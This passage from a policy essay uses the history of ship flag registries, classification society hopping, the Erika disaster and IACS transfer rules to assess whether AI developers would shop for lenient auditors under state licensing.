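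States have less freedom to use refusal as a bargaining tool. Mississippi refused milk from Louisiana because Louisiana had not signed an agreement to accept Mississippi's milk in return. The Supreme Court struck down that condition in *Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Co. v. Cottrell* (1976). The Court noted that the agreement could have obliged Mississippi to accept milk that fell below its own standards, so the condition did little to protect health. Automatic reciprocal recognition of AI auditors would have the same defect, because a state's willingness to accept other states' auditors is not evidence that its own are competent.

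The federal government may test these limits. Levi and colleagues report that Illinois passed its act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, including on Commerce Clause grounds. A state that wants to turn away weak auditors should therefore publish its tests, apply them to local firms too and record its reasons for each rejection.

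## Whether shipowners chose lenient flags and classification societies

Nobody can yet observe whether developers would shop for a lenient licensing state, but shipowners have been able to shop for a flag for about a century. Many moved to registers with looser requirements, though much of the benefit came from cheaper crews and lower taxes, which an AI auditor's license can't offer. The choice of classification society is a closer parallel because the owner is mainly choosing an inspector.

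### From Panama to Liberia

American owners began moving ships to Panama's register in the 1920s. The first ships to move included two passenger liners whose owner wanted to keep serving alcohol during Prohibition. Other owners soon followed because they could hire cheaper foreign crews. Early in the Second World War, American companies used Panama's flag to carry supplies to Britain after Congress had barred US ships from the war zone. Liberia opened its register in 1948 with help from Edward Stettinius, a former US Secretary of State, and Cyprus, Malta and the Marshall Islands later opened theirs. Private companies in Virginia now run the Liberian and Marshallese registers.

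The share of ships flying a flag foreign to their owners or operators rose from 21.6 percent in the 1970s to 67 percent in 2008, according to Luo, Fan and Li's *Flag Choice Behaviour in the World Merchant Fleet*. At the start of 2026, the world fleet had a capacity of 2.5 billion deadweight tons, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Liberia had 447 million tons (about 18 percent), Panama 350 million (14 percent) and the Marshall Islands 318 million (13 percent). With Singapore and Hong Kong, the five largest registers held 58 percent.

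Few of these ships have much connection to the country whose flag they fly. Greek companies own the largest fleet, at 397 million tons, yet only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, from the Institute of Shipping Economics and Logistics (ISL). Owners also move between open registers. ISL reports that Panama recently lost 3.9 percent of its tonnage in one year, while Liberia gained 6.1 percent and Malta 7.6 percent.

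Most tonnage today is not registered under the worst flags, as we would expect if most owners had wanted the weakest inspections available. The five largest open registers each have at most one negative mark out of 19 in the latest ratings by the International Chamber of Shipping, an industry association, according to Marine Link's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). These ratings come after decades of pressure from port inspectors, so they don't show that the same registers were strict when they were growing fastest.

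### Tax, crews and inspections

An owner who changes a ship's flag also changes its tax regime, crewing rules, fees and enforcer. To separate these factors, Luo and colleagues studied 48,477 cargo ships of more than 400 gross tons. They treated each ship's flag as evidence of its operator's preferences, so they didn't have to rely on shipowners to admit that they prefer lax inspections.

Their first model estimates the probability that a ship flies a foreign flag. They ran it separately for operators from countries with closed registers, which mostly serve national owners, and for operators from countries with open registers. The table shows results for the closed-register group, which was much larger. The estimates describe small changes around an average ship, so the figures for larger changes are approximate.

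| Difference in the ship or its home country | Change in the probability of a foreign flag |
|---|---|
| Operator's own country built the ship | 17 points lower |
| Ship ten years older at registration | 7 points higher |
| Top income tax rate 20 points higher at home | 4 points higher |
| Strictest crew nationality rules at home instead of none | 10 points higher |
| One more bad mark against the home country's flag | 7 points lower |

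The crew result makes sense because a US-flagged ship needs American officers and a crew that is at least three-quarters American, while Panama and Liberia have no nationality rule. The tax result probably understates the role of tax, because the researchers used the top personal income tax rate, which may be quite different from the rate a shipping company pays.

The last row is the best evidence in the study that leniency attracts owners. Operators tended to keep their home country's flag if that country enforced international rules badly and to leave it if the country enforced them well. They were also more likely to leave if port inspectors checked that country's ships more often.

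This result is uncertain, partly because the marks are a rough measure of how strict a flag's inspectors are. They came from an industry table that covers several aspects of a flag's performance. Open registers averaged 2.56 bad marks in that table and closed registers 2.96, so the typical ship that left a closed register was not obviously moving to a worse enforcer. Countries that enforce shipping rules well also tend to have high wages, and the researchers' controls for income per head, tax and crew rules can't capture every cost of operating from Norway or Japan.

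Other things being equal, operators were more likely to leave a home flag with a high rate of ship losses, which suggests that they were not simply seeking lax safety standards. An owner may want to avoid both demanding inspectors and the insurance bills and suspicion that come with a flag whose ships often sink.

Ships leaving closed registers tended to have certificates from members of IACS. Among operators from open-registry countries, however, ships with those certificates were less likely to leave, which suggests that the poorer ships were the ones moving. Luo and colleagues infer that these operators were looking for lower requirements. That is plausible, but in this group neither enforcement nor inspection rates significantly predicted whether a ship took a foreign flag. Both did predict which kind of open register the operator chose, though the researchers' categories are odd because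 they group Cambodia, whose ships had a notorious safety record, with Hong Kong and Singapore.

Registration fees also affect which flag owners choose. By their estimates, if Panama raised its fee by 10 percent, the probability that a ship chose Panama would fall by about 5.5 percent, while the probability would rise by 3.2 percent for Liberia and 1.4 percent for Singapore. A register therefore loses business mainly to similar registers. This supports the idea of a fee motive, since a register that depends on fees has a reason to avoid driving owners away. That motive is very weak in current US measures on AI auditors.

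Some registers have nonetheless given up customers. Belize began cleaning up its register in 2003 and removed hundreds of potentially dangerous ships, according to The Maritime Executive's *Flag and Class*. A register can decide that a bad reputation costs it more than the fees it would lose by removing ships.

The clearest recent case of owners changing flags to escape a rule concerns sanctions and has little to do with safety inspections. Lloyd's List's *Flag hopping hits unprecedented levels among sanctioned fleet* reported that 36 percent of the ships that governments sanctioned in 2025 had already changed flag, and that the average time to a first change had fallen from 85 days to 45. But some registers expel sanctioned ships, so a change of flag may reflect the old register's strictness as much as the new one's leniency.

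The growth of open registries is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that AI developers would shop for the most lenient licensing state. Far fewer shipowners might have switched registries if leniency had been the only benefit.

### How shipowners became the inspectors' customers

Classification societies first worked for insurers, not shipowners. Durr (1997), in *An Analysis of the Potential Liability of Classification Societies*, traces them to insurers who had been setting premiums based on gossip from coffee houses and dockside inns. Lloyd's Register dates from 1760 and France's Bureau Veritas from 1828. A society that overrated an unsound ship would have been misleading the insurers who paid it.

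This changed in the late 19th century. Shipowners wanted ratings that would stay valid for a fixed period after a thorough survey, and were willing to pay for them. The fees helped the societies improve their technical work. The societies eventually cut their ties with insurers and moved closer to owners, an arrangement that Durr calls "clearly a system vulnerable to abuse." Insurers still wanted the certificates but no longer hired the inspector. Marine insurers thus lost the power to discipline inspectors, which some people hope insurers will have over AI auditors.

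Many flag states lacked the staff or money to inspect ships that might never visit their ports, so they then authorized classification societies to issue the certificates that international safety conventions require. The same society could now inspect a ship for both its owner and its flag state, and the owner paid for both inspections. An owner could therefore replace the government's inspector by changing societies, without changing flag.

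Suppose a classification society's surveyor tells a shipowner to replace a large area of corroded steel. The owner can pay for the steel and lose weeks of income while the ship is in a yard, or ask whether another society would accept less. The owner usually needs a certificate from some society, because insurers, ports and companies that hire ships expect one. According to Durr, some owners wanted only enough certification to satisfy insurers and customers, at the lowest possible price.

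Durr cites a trade press claim that more than 4,000 ships moved into or out of IACS societies between 1995 and 1996. This shows how easily owners could move, but not why they did. An owner might change societies because another had surveyors in more convenient ports, or to put a newly bought ship in the same society as the rest of the fleet.

In Marine Link's *What Should be the Role of Class?* (2003), Robert Somerville, head of the American Bureau of Shipping, said that an owner under commercial pressure would run a ship until its classification society found it below standard, and would do everything possible to delay that finding. He also said that shipyards played societies off against each other to save 250 tons of steel on a tanker that weighed about 38,000 tons empty, a saving of less than 1 percent.

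In the same article, Ugo Salerno, who ran the Italian society RINA and chaired IACS, said that competition drove up standards, but that once the societies' rules had diverged too far, they should compete only on service. Hadfield and Clark say much the same about private AI regulators. Salerno's remark is a useful warning because the societies had competed for over a century before their leaders agreed to write common rules for the strength of new ships.

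Societies could also be strict even when it lost them business. Norway's Det Norske Veritas said in 2003 that a program for finding suspect ships had helped it drop 32 ships that year and put 40 more under special surveillance. At the time, public anger over two large oil spills, one of them from the *Erika*, had made lenience dangerous for a society's reputation.

### The *Erika*

On December 12, 1999, the Maltese-flagged tanker *Erika* broke in two in a storm off Brittany while carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Oil fouled several hundred kilometers of French coast. The *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*, by France's permanent commission of inquiry into accidents at sea (CPEM), lists eight names and four classification societies for the ship over its 24 years, during which it sailed under the open registries of Panama, Liberia and Malta. All four societies were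 members of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS).

The dates only partly fit a long search for a lenient inspector. The *Erika* had been under Malta's flag since 1990 and kept it for its last nine years. In that period its owners changed classification societies twice, from the American Bureau of Shipping to Bureau Veritas in 1993 and then to RINA in June 1998. Malta had authorized both Bureau Veritas and RINA to certify the ship on its behalf, so the owners did the equivalent of changing AI auditors without changing the licensing state.

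The ship had no shortage of inspections. These were the ones that bore most directly on its condition:

| Date | Inspector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 1997 | Bureau Veritas | Unacceptable corrosion in the No. 2 ballast tanks |
| December 1997 | Port inspectors, Rotterdam | 24-hour detention; corrosion in the crew quarters |
| February 1998 | RINA, before accepting the ship | Not acceptable without further checks and repairs |
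| May 1998 | Port inspectors, Stavanger | 11 deficiencies, including hull corrosion; no detention |
| June to August 1998 | RINA, at a shipyard in Montenegro | Highest class, after repairs |
| May 1999 | Port inspectors, Sardinia | Certificates checked; no deficiencies |
| November 1999 | RINA | More thinning steel; new measurements due by January 2000 |

The February 1998 survey suggests that RINA was not simply the lenient option. RINA's surveyor spent two days aboard and found that parts of the deck had lost between 18 and 68 percent of their thickness. The deck plating had holes, frames in the No. 2 ballast tanks were cracked, and the tanks' ladders were so corroded that the tanks were hard to inspect. After reading the report, the ship's manager, an Italian company called Panship, dropped a plan to move the ship to RINA in March.

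The Erika's Bureau Veritas certificate expired on June 4, 1998, when the ship was due for its special survey, the most demanding of the five-year cycle. Bureau Veritas extended the certificate by a few days so the ship could sail empty to the shipyard. Oil & Gas Journal's *Erika spill prompts maritime safety review* likewise reported that Bureau Veritas had declared the ship unfit to carry any cargo until it had an overdue check. The ship then moved to another classification society, RINA, which carried out the special survey.

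An owner looking for leniency would move at this point, because a society's demands are most expensive at a special survey. An owner with innocent reasons might also find it convenient to move then, because the new society has to survey the ship thoroughly anyway. CPEM found that the owner changed societies on the advice of Panship, which was based in Ravenna and may have had ordinary reasons to prefer an Italian society. The investigators did not establish that the owner left to escape repairs.

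The shipyard work is more damning, though it too has more than one explanation. Workers replaced about 100 tonnes of steel. RINA's surveyor wasn't there all the time, and the yard fitted some deck plates 12 millimeters thick where 16 was required. Planning for a special survey normally starts nearly a year ahead, and there had not been enough time for that. A contractor approved by RINA measured the steel at about 7,000 points, which CPEM considered too few for a ship of that size.

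The ship passed on those measurements, because CPEM calculated that the weakest section of the deck was still 3.4 percent stronger than the IACS minimum for an old ship. But pieces from the wreck had lost more than 30 percent of their thickness, and the investigators found small spots of deep corrosion that an average would have hidden. RINA could therefore have certified an unsafe ship by applying the rules honestly to poor measurements. An outsider can't easily tell this from leniency, and would have just as much trouble judging an AI auditor that runs too few tests.

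In November 1999 a RINA surveyor again saw thinning steel in the No. 2 tanks but did not measure it. He asked for measurements by the end of January and extended the ship's certificates until then. The ship sank 18 days after the survey ended. Any inspector who finds a possible defect has to decide whether the customer must stop work at once or may continue for a while. A wish to keep the customer could do harm at that point, even if no one writes a false report.

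Other inspectors didn't make up for this. Port officials and oil company inspectors usually came aboard while the ship was handling cargo, when they could hardly enter the tanks. Oil companies had the ship inspected seven times in its last year, but none of their inspectors examined the structure inside the ballast tanks. The inspection in Sardinia lowered the ship's risk score, although the officials had looked only at its papers.

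Malta did worse than RINA on at least one occasion. In August 1999, RINA audited Panship at Malta's request, found serious failings in the company's safety management, and recommended that Malta suspend its safety certificate. Malta didn't act, and RINA couldn't withdraw the certificate itself. CPEM thought a suspension might have forced Panship to rethink its procedures and changed what followed. A strict auditor is of limited use if the government that authorized it ignores its findings.

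Information could also be lost when a ship changed societies. Most of the *Erika*'s seven sister ships had suffered structural problems, but the French investigators said the societies that classed them hadn't shared information about them. RINA's chief executive also told Marine Link that no information on this history had been available, though his company had an interest in saying so. A new AI auditor could similarly lack information about past problems, even if the developer had good reasons for changing auditors.

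Few disputed the physical cause of the Erika's loss. According to ITIC's *ERIKA*, experts appointed by the French courts concluded that corrosion in the No. 2 ballast tanks made the loss inevitable. According to a presentation by the law firm Hesketh Henry, Malta's own report attributed the loss to a combination of causes, including corrosion, the repairs, the design and the quality of RINA's survey. CPEM added that the ship earned too little to cover its costs unless its owners cut maintenance drastically. An owner in that position has a strong reason to want a lenient survey, whichever society carries it out.

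### Do worse ships move more often?

One ship can't show how common this was. Cariou and Wolff (2011) provide the most direct test in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, using six years of port inspection data on 7,500 ships. They jointly estimate whether a ship changed flag and whether it changed classification society, allowing for unmeasured factors that affect both. This is sensible because a new owner might well change both at once.

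In the study, ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and society, and ships that had changed before were more likely to change again. We would expect this pattern if owners were shopping for leniency, and it makes it hard to argue that they changed only for reasons unrelated to their ships' condition.

But it doesn't show that the ships went to more lenient inspectors. Port officials use a ship's flag and society to decide which ships to inspect, and Cariou and Wolff set out to test whether owners change them to avoid future inspections. An owner with that aim would want a flag and a society with good reputations, but the hoppers would also include any owner who switched to an undemanding society, even one with a poor reputation, to avoid repairs.

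Another explanation is that owners often sell a ship as it ages, and the buyer may prefer a different flag and society. A ship in poor condition that is sold every few years will also change flags and societies often, even if none of its buyers compares how strict the inspectors are.

Comparisons across flags have a similar problem. They show that flags differ in safety, but are less useful for working out whether lax flags made ships unsafe or owners of unsafe ships chose lax flags. Luo and colleagues describe a study by Alderton and Winchester of casualties from 1997 to 1999, which found worse safety records among open registries. Li and Wonham's study of 20 years of ship losses also found that open-registry ships were more likely to be substandard, although some open registries had acceptable records.

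*Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2009) examined 26,515 inspections around the Indian Ocean from 2002 to 2006. The ship's age accounted for 40 percent of the explanation of which ships were detained, the recognized organization (the private inspector authorized by the flag government) for 31 percent, and the place of inspection for 17 percent. Everything else, including any effect of the flag, accounted for the remaining 12 percent. This suggests that which private inspector a ship uses matters a good deal, perhaps more than which government authorized the inspector.

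Other studies give the flag a larger role. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, found from 4,080 Swedish observations that age, ship type and flag all predicted the number of deficiencies. *On ship Detentions* (2023), which used European and Asian data from 2010 to 2021, found that both classification society and flag were important. How much the flag matters probably depends on which ships visit a region and how inspectors choose among them. Sabine Knapp, who studies ship inspections, told TradeWinds that inspection regimes generally overemphasize flag and past detentions. If inspectors examine ships from a suspect flag more closely, they will find more deficiencies on those ships.

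Age is the hardest factor to account for. In an invented example, inspectors detain 2 percent of newer ships and 8 percent of older ones, whatever their flag. Four-fifths of the ships under Flag A are newer, and four-fifths of those under Flag B are older. Flag A's detention rate is then 3.2 percent (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8) and Flag B's is 6.8 percent (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Flag B looks more than twice as bad, although the two flags are equally strict. Ship age may affect the detention rate of St. Kitts and Nevis in a similar way. According to The Maritime Executive, its register serves owners from developing countries who often operate older ships.

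Researchers can compare ships of the same age so that a flag doesn't look lenient merely because its ships are old. But if Flag B has so many old ships because their owners know it will be lenient, adjusting for age removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure and can hide shopping.

The type of ship causes the same difficulty. Nearly half the ships that major European operators used for heavy fuel and similar cargoes were over 20 years old, according to CPEM, and ships in that trade were statistically the most likely to have accidents. Heavy fuel is less demanding to carry than petrol, so it goes to older ships at low rates, which leave little money for maintenance. If a study finds more accidents under one society, the reason may be that the society has many customers in this trade.

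Gujarat's regulators and researchers avoided such problems by assigning auditors at random. Nobody has assigned ships to flags or societies that way, so we can't tell from the shipping evidence how much danger leniency added. The evidence does fit the earlier worked example, in which a lenient auditor was most valuable to the developer with the most to lose from an honest finding. Owners of sound ships had little to gain from an easy survey, so their good behavior is weak evidence of what an owner facing a ruinous repair bill would do.

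## Whether an association of auditors can hold a common minimum

Classification societies could give shipowners less reason to leave a strict society by agreeing on a common minimum standard. The largest have been trying to do this since 1968 through their international association, IACS. They have had some success, though often only after a disaster or under government pressure.

### What members agree to

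The idea came from governments, which used a 1930 international convention on load lines, the marks that show how low a loaded ship may sit in the water, to urge the societies to make their standards of hull strength more uniform. Seven societies founded IACS in Hamburg on September 11, 1968, according to a chronology by IACS (2024). By 2024 it had twelve members. IACS's *Classification societies* counts more than 50 organizations that offer some form of ship classification, but estimates that IACS members class over 90 percent of commercial tonnage in international trade. An owner who dislikes the members' minimum can switch to a society outside IACS, but many insurers and customers trust those societies less.

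IACS's *Commitments Offered to the European Commission under Article 9 of Council Regulation* sets out the entry conditions IACS adopted in 2009. A society must publish its own rules for ships, employ enough surveyors around the world for the size of its fleet, and have extensive experience assessing ship design and construction. It must be independent of shipowners, shipbuilders and other businesses that could bias it. IACS can suspend or remove a member that stops meeting the conditions.

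Members also accept two kinds of technical rule. Unified requirements are minimums that any member may exceed, and a member may opt out of all or part of one if it gives the others its technical reasons. The common structural rules allow no opt-outs. They set hull strength for oil tankers and bulk carriers with building contracts signed on or after April 1, 2006, which leaves shipyards little room to pressure societies into requiring less steel on these ships. The rules don't cover container ships.

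Common rules do little good if members ignore them, so in 1991 IACS agreed on a quality scheme under which auditors check the members themselves. The scheme builds on ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management, and adds requirements specific to classification. According to IACS, independent certification bodies now carry out the audits. IACS (2023) gives detailed rules for conducting audits, listing recognized auditors, and handling complaints and appeals.

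Under the 2009 commitments, each society chooses its own certification body, so a society could shop for an undemanding auditor of its own. IACS reduces this risk by vetting the certification bodies and checking their audits for inconsistencies.

IACS has removed a society over safety at least once. The Polish Register of Shipping became a full member in 1970 and an associate in 1998. In March 2000 the ship *Leader L* sank, killing 18 people. IACS investigated and withdrew the register's associate status on June 1. The register did not return until 2011.

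RINA, a founding member, kept its place after the *Erika* sank, and its chief executive became chair of IACS in 2003. This doesn't prove favoritism, because one of the two societies may have made more serious mistakes than the other. But an association of competitors will find it easier to expel a marginal member than a founder, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether it had treated them equally.

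### When the transfer agreement began

IACS addresses class hopping most directly through its agreement on ships that change societies. It has rewritten the agreement several times, so sources give different dates for it. The current series, PR1A, applies to transfers that owners requested on or after July 1, 2009. Gulf News' *IACS enforces revision of transfer of class agreement* reported new rules from July 1, 2001, which IACS had drawn up after the *Erika* sank.

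The Transfer of Class Agreement began before either date. A summary of a proposed EU law dated March 21, 2000, in the European Parliament's *Maritime safety* (2000), describes the agreement as already adopted and implemented by IACS. It probably dates from the 1990s, since IACS deleted an earlier procedure, PR1, in January 2000, and the procedures that replaced it, PR1A to PR1D, all concern gaining, changing or losing class.

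The early version evidently still allowed some class hopping. After the *Erika* sank, the American Bureau of Shipping, Det Norske Veritas and Lloyd's Register announced their own plans to stop it, according to MarineLink's *ABS, DNV, LR Take Action*. David Moorhouse of Lloyd's Register gave the example of a 25-year-old ship that needed four major repairs. A shipping company official complained to MarineLink that societies had not made sure owners finished required repairs before switching.

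The most important change in 2001 gave a society taking on a ship the right to see its full classification history, and required the ship's previous societies to share their records. IACS acknowledged at the time that most ships changing societies were not substandard, so it designed the rules to let honest owners move while making it harder to hide a bad ship.

### How a ship changes societies

Under IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021), the owner asks the new society in writing to accept the ship and authorizes it to obtain the ship's status from the old one. The new society has two working days to notify the old society, which then has two working days to send a full list of overdue surveys and conditions of class. A condition of class is a repair, survey or other measure that the owner must complete by a set date to keep the ship's certificate. The old society must also warn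 of any survey it has carried out but not yet written up that might lead to more demands.

Within a month, the old society must make its survey records available, including the steel thickness measurements from the last special survey and any taken since. It must also pass on records it holds from earlier transfers since July 2001, and the new society can ask earlier societies for theirs. An owner can't hide an unfavorable measurement by changing societies twice, as long as all the societies involved belong to the scheme.

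Overdue repairs remain due when a ship changes societies. If the ship is under 15 years old, the new society may deal with them, but it must follow the old society's specification. If the ship is 15 or older, the old society must itself see the work completed. Until then, the new society may not issue even an interim certificate. Repairs that are not yet due keep their original deadlines. If an overdue repair comes to light after the ship has its interim certificate, the owner must normally deal with it at the first port of call or lose the certificate.

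The new society must also survey the ship, even if the records show nothing overdue. The minimum depends mainly on age:

| Ship | Minimum hull survey on entry |
|---|---|
| Under 5 years old | Annual survey |
| 5 to 10 years | Annual survey and a sample of ballast spaces |
| 10 to 20 years | Annual survey and a sample of ballast and cargo spaces |
| 15 to 20 years, if a tanker or bulk carrier | Special or intermediate survey, whichever is due next |
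| 20 years or older | Special survey |

The new society may reuse the old one's recent thickness measurements, but it has to check them with some of its own. Before it issues an interim certificate, it must also give the flag state three working days to add instructions.

If the old society has clear grounds to believe that the new one broke these rules, it must raise the matter, and IACS has a complaints procedure for disputes the two can't settle. This is a clever arrangement because the old society has just lost a customer and so has good reason to check on the new one.

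Members may do more than the minimum. Lloyd's Register's *Transfer of class* promises an extra inspection of ships aged 15 or older before the society formally takes them on. But the societies still compete for these ships, and the same page promises to make the process "hassle-free."

### What the procedure can't stop

The transfer rules remove much, but not all, of the profit from class hopping. An owner must still make repairs that an inspector has already ordered, but can avoid some future ones by moving to a more lenient society. Suppose, with invented figures, that an owner has $2 million of overdue repairs. A more lenient society would not require them and would demand $100,000 less in other repairs each year. Changing societies costs $200,000. Without the transfer rules, the owner gains $2.3 million over five years by moving (2 + 0.5 − 0.2). With the rules, the owner still has to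 pay for the overdue repairs and gains only $300,000.

A repair counts as overdue only if its deadline has passed when the old society receives the new one's request. If the owner switches before the deadline, the repair is still required, but the new society judges whether the work meets the old society's specification. Its surveyor might be lenient to please a new customer.

The rules have other gaps. If the old society doesn't reply within three working days, the new one may rely on status information the owner supplies, although the owner must still meet all the conditions. Both societies' duties last for six months after a ship leaves class, so an owner willing to lay up a ship for longer could come back under a different procedure. The most serious gap is that PR1A binds only societies subject to the quality scheme, so an owner can still take a bad ship to one of the many societies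 outside it.

The 2001 rules might not have saved the *Erika* either. RINA did carry out a special survey when it took the ship on, but the measurements and repairs at the shipyard were poor. Rules on transfers can ensure that a survey takes place, but not that the surveyor does it well.

IACS has also limited the favors a society can do for its existing customers. Its *Procedure for Suspension and Reinstatement or Withdrawal of Class* (2019) makes suspension automatic, with some exceptions, if a ship's five-year certificate expires before the owner has completed the special survey. Because the rule is automatic, a society can refuse a request for more time without seeming less accommodating than its rivals.

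The rules have been stable since 2021. The latest version took effect on January 1, 2026, and IACS's *Technical Background (TB) documents for PRs issued after 1 July 2009* (2025) describes mostly small changes. One requires more plans when a passenger ship changes societies, after the European Commission complained that essential plans, such as those for fire control, were sometimes missing. Another lets surveyors look at the outside of certain oil tanks instead of going inside.

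### A safety standard or a cartel?

Competitors that agree on minimum standards and decide who may join them can use that power to keep rivals out. On January 29, 2008, in competition case 39416, European Commission officials raided IACS's secretariat and the head offices of Bureau Veritas, Det Norske Veritas, Germanischer Lloyd, Lloyd's Register and RINA. The Commission was concerned that IACS had shut other societies out of its membership, its technical work and the background documents that explain its rules. A competent society that was shut out could lose business, because insurers and shipowners often treat membership as a sign of quality.

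The case ended in October 2009 with no finding that IACS had broken competition law. In return, IACS made binding commitments:

- It would judge applicants by published criteria, and anyone it rejected could appeal to an independent board.
- Outside certification bodies would audit members, and non-members could ask for the same audit.
- Non-members could take part in its technical working groups.
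- It would publish its rules and the reasoning behind them, and any society could copy the rules for free.

These were good remedies because they opened the association without lowering its standards. The Indian Register joined as a full member in 2010, the Croatian and Polish registers in 2011, and Türk Loydu in 2023. The case probably also made the quality scheme more credible, since outside auditors replaced IACS's own. IACS reports that the investigation led to heavy legal fees and seriously delayed some of its work.

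Non-members have made less use of their right to take part. According to IACS, none contributed to any of the eight revisions of the transfer procedure between July 2015 and November 2024. They may have been satisfied with the rules or had no staff to spare.

Some IACS membership conditions still favor large, established firms. Members contribute equally to its funding, which is a heavier burden for a small society than for Lloyd's Register. New members may also have to wait up to three years for a vote. If AI auditors formed a similar association and required extensive experience auditing frontier models, they would exclude almost everyone, including some of the people best able to do the work.

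A classification society may not need full membership of IACS to win the market's trust. The Indian Register was still an associate in May 2000 when London's marine insurers recognized it, so owners of ships it classed no longer paid extra for insurance, according to Hansa's *Report on the international classification societies*. The insurers judged quality for themselves, which weakened IACS's power to exclude societies.

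### Removing the Russian Register

In March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, IACS removed the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping, a member since 1969. IACS is based in London, and the statement in Maritime London's *IACS Council withdraws Russian Register's membership of IACS* (2022) cited British sanctions and outside legal advice. Under the IACS charter, at least 75 percent of members had to agree to the removal.

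The Russian Register had not failed a quality audit. In *International Association of Classification Societies has taken an illegitimate decision to withdraw* (2022), the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping said the IACS Council had accepted that the register's competence and commitment to safety were not in doubt. It also complained that the chair had proposed its removal on March 10 and the members had voted by secret ballot the next day. This is one side's account, but IACS's own statement doesn't mention any failure in the register's work either.

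The Russian Maritime Register of Shipping appealed to the independent board that IACS had created after the competition case. According to the register's *Results of consideration of the RS appeal against withdrawal from IACS membership* (2023), the panel understood why IACS had acted, but also why the register felt the decision had been rushed and lacked transparency. IACS's chronology to July 2024 does not show the register rejoining.

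IACS may have had little choice under British law, but the case shows that such an association can expel a competitor within a day for reasons unrelated to the quality of its inspections. Membership is therefore an imperfect measure of a society's standards. An association of AI auditors could come under similar pressure if the government of the country where it is based wanted it to drop a foreign auditor.

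The Russian Maritime Register of Shipping stayed in business after its removal from IACS. Its *Information instruction for shipowners following the IACS Council decision*, issued after the vote, counted 68 flag states that still recognized the Register. Lloyd's List expected the removal to make it harder for Russian-controlled ships to keep their insurance. An association can withdraw its approval, but it relies on insurers, customers and governments to give that approval value.

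The EU did not withdraw its recognition of the register until October 7, 2022, nearly seven months after the IACS vote, PortNews reported. For months before that, EU countries could still authorize the register to certify ships, even though it was under EU financial sanctions. Lloyd's List's *Russian class society remains EU 'recognised organisation'* called this a "limbo state".

### The public rules above the association

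The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, sets rules for any society that a flag state authorizes, whether or not the society belongs to IACS. Under its code for recognized organizations, which took effect in 2015, a society must be independent, have enough qualified staff and run a quality system that outsiders audit. The flag state must sign a formal agreement with the society and oversee its work. These rules are mandatory, but the code's detailed guidance on how to oversee a society is only advisory.

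The code's main weakness is that flag states apply it. IMO can't fine a society or cancel its authorization, so a flag state that has few inspectors, or is reluctant to annoy shipowners, can formally comply with the code while checking very little. The problem of the lenient licensor remains because each flag state interprets the common code for itself.

Governments have also borrowed IACS's transfer rules. IMO's *Guidelines for Administrations to Ensure the Adequacy of Transfer of Class-Related Matters* contains nearly the same provisions for recognized organizations, but worded with "should" rather than as firm duties. Liberia goes further by applying PR1A, with some exceptions, to ships that change societies while under its flag or when joining it, according to Liberia Maritime Authority's *Change of Class* (2025). Flag states can thus close part of the gap that IACS leaves, because they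 can bind societies outside IACS.

The EU has the strongest version. In 2000, the European Commission proposed that the main provisions of the transfer agreement bind every society the EU recognized, including those outside IACS. EU Regulation 391/2009 now contains such duties, and PR1A cites it as the reason for consulting the flag state before a new society issues a certificate.

Under the regulation, the European Commission decides which societies EU countries may authorize. The Commission and the country that sponsored a society assess it together at least every two years, and the Commission relies on inspections by the European Maritime Safety Agency. It can fine a society up to 5 percent of its average yearly turnover from the work the regulation covers. It can also withdraw recognition for repeated and serious failures, which would end the society's official work for every EU flag.

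The regulation also required the recognized societies to set up a separate body, QACE, to assess and certify their quality systems. QACE must be able to act independently of the societies. The EU therefore has both its own inspectors and QACE's assessors, so it doesn't have to rely on IACS's assurance that its members are competent.

This system deals with licensor shopping more directly than IACS does. Malta runs one of the largest open registries, but it may authorize only societies that the EU recognizes. After Malta dropped the Russian Register, it had 11 societies left, according to GVZH's *Removal of Russian Maritime Register of Shipping from Transport Malta's list*. An owner who moves a ship from Greece's flag to Malta's still has to use a society from the same European list. The two countries can differ in how closely they supervise the societies, but neither can attract owners by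 licensing an incompetent society.

A shipowner can still switch to a flag outside the EU, although ports may then inspect the ship more often. A group of US states that kept a shared list of AI auditors would have the same weakness if a developer could use an auditor from outside the group.

### Do members' ships have better records?

Port authorities publish tables that rank societies by how often inspectors detain ships each society has certified. IACS members usually rank near the top, and the worst performers are mostly small societies outside the association. Lloyd's Register advertises that it ranks second in the European table and first with the US Coast Guard and the Australian authorities. The Korean Register told Hansa that it had gone nine years without US inspectors blaming it for a ship's detention.

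These are advertisements, but the Korean figure at least uses a sensible measure, because it counts only detentions that inspectors blame on the society. The society may not be at fault if a ship is detained because the crew can't launch a lifeboat, but its surveyor should probably have noticed a deck that has been rusting for years. This measure removes some of the effect of differences between good and bad owners, but not all of it, because a surveyor of old ships has many more defects to miss.

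Cariou, Mejia and Wolff considered ship age separately in their Indian Ocean study, so it is unlikely that members look better only because they class newer ships. But members may also look better because careful owners choose well-regarded societies, and ship inspectors can't easily see how careful an owner is.

The transfer rules could widen the gap without making shipping safer. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 ships, members class 900, of which 45 (5 percent) are dangerous, and non-members class 100, of which 10 (10 percent) are dangerous. Members then tighten their rules, and the owners of 20 dangerous ships move to non-members to avoid repairs. Members now have 25 dangerous ships out of 880, or 2.8 percent, and non-members have 30 out of 120, or 25 percent. The members' record looks far better, but the fleet still has 55 dangerous ships.

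The tightening would have helped if some of those owners had repaired or scrapped their ships instead of moving them. To find out, researchers would need to count dangerous ships across the whole fleet, including those that had left the member societies, rather than rely on detention rates for each society.

A fairer comparison would follow the same society before and after it joined or left. The Croatian Register was outside IACS from the end of 2004 until May 2011, and the Polish Register from 2000 until 2011. If their ships' records improved after they joined, and similar societies' records did not, membership would explain some of the improvement. Even then, a society might raise its standards to qualify, in which case the improvement would appear before it joined.

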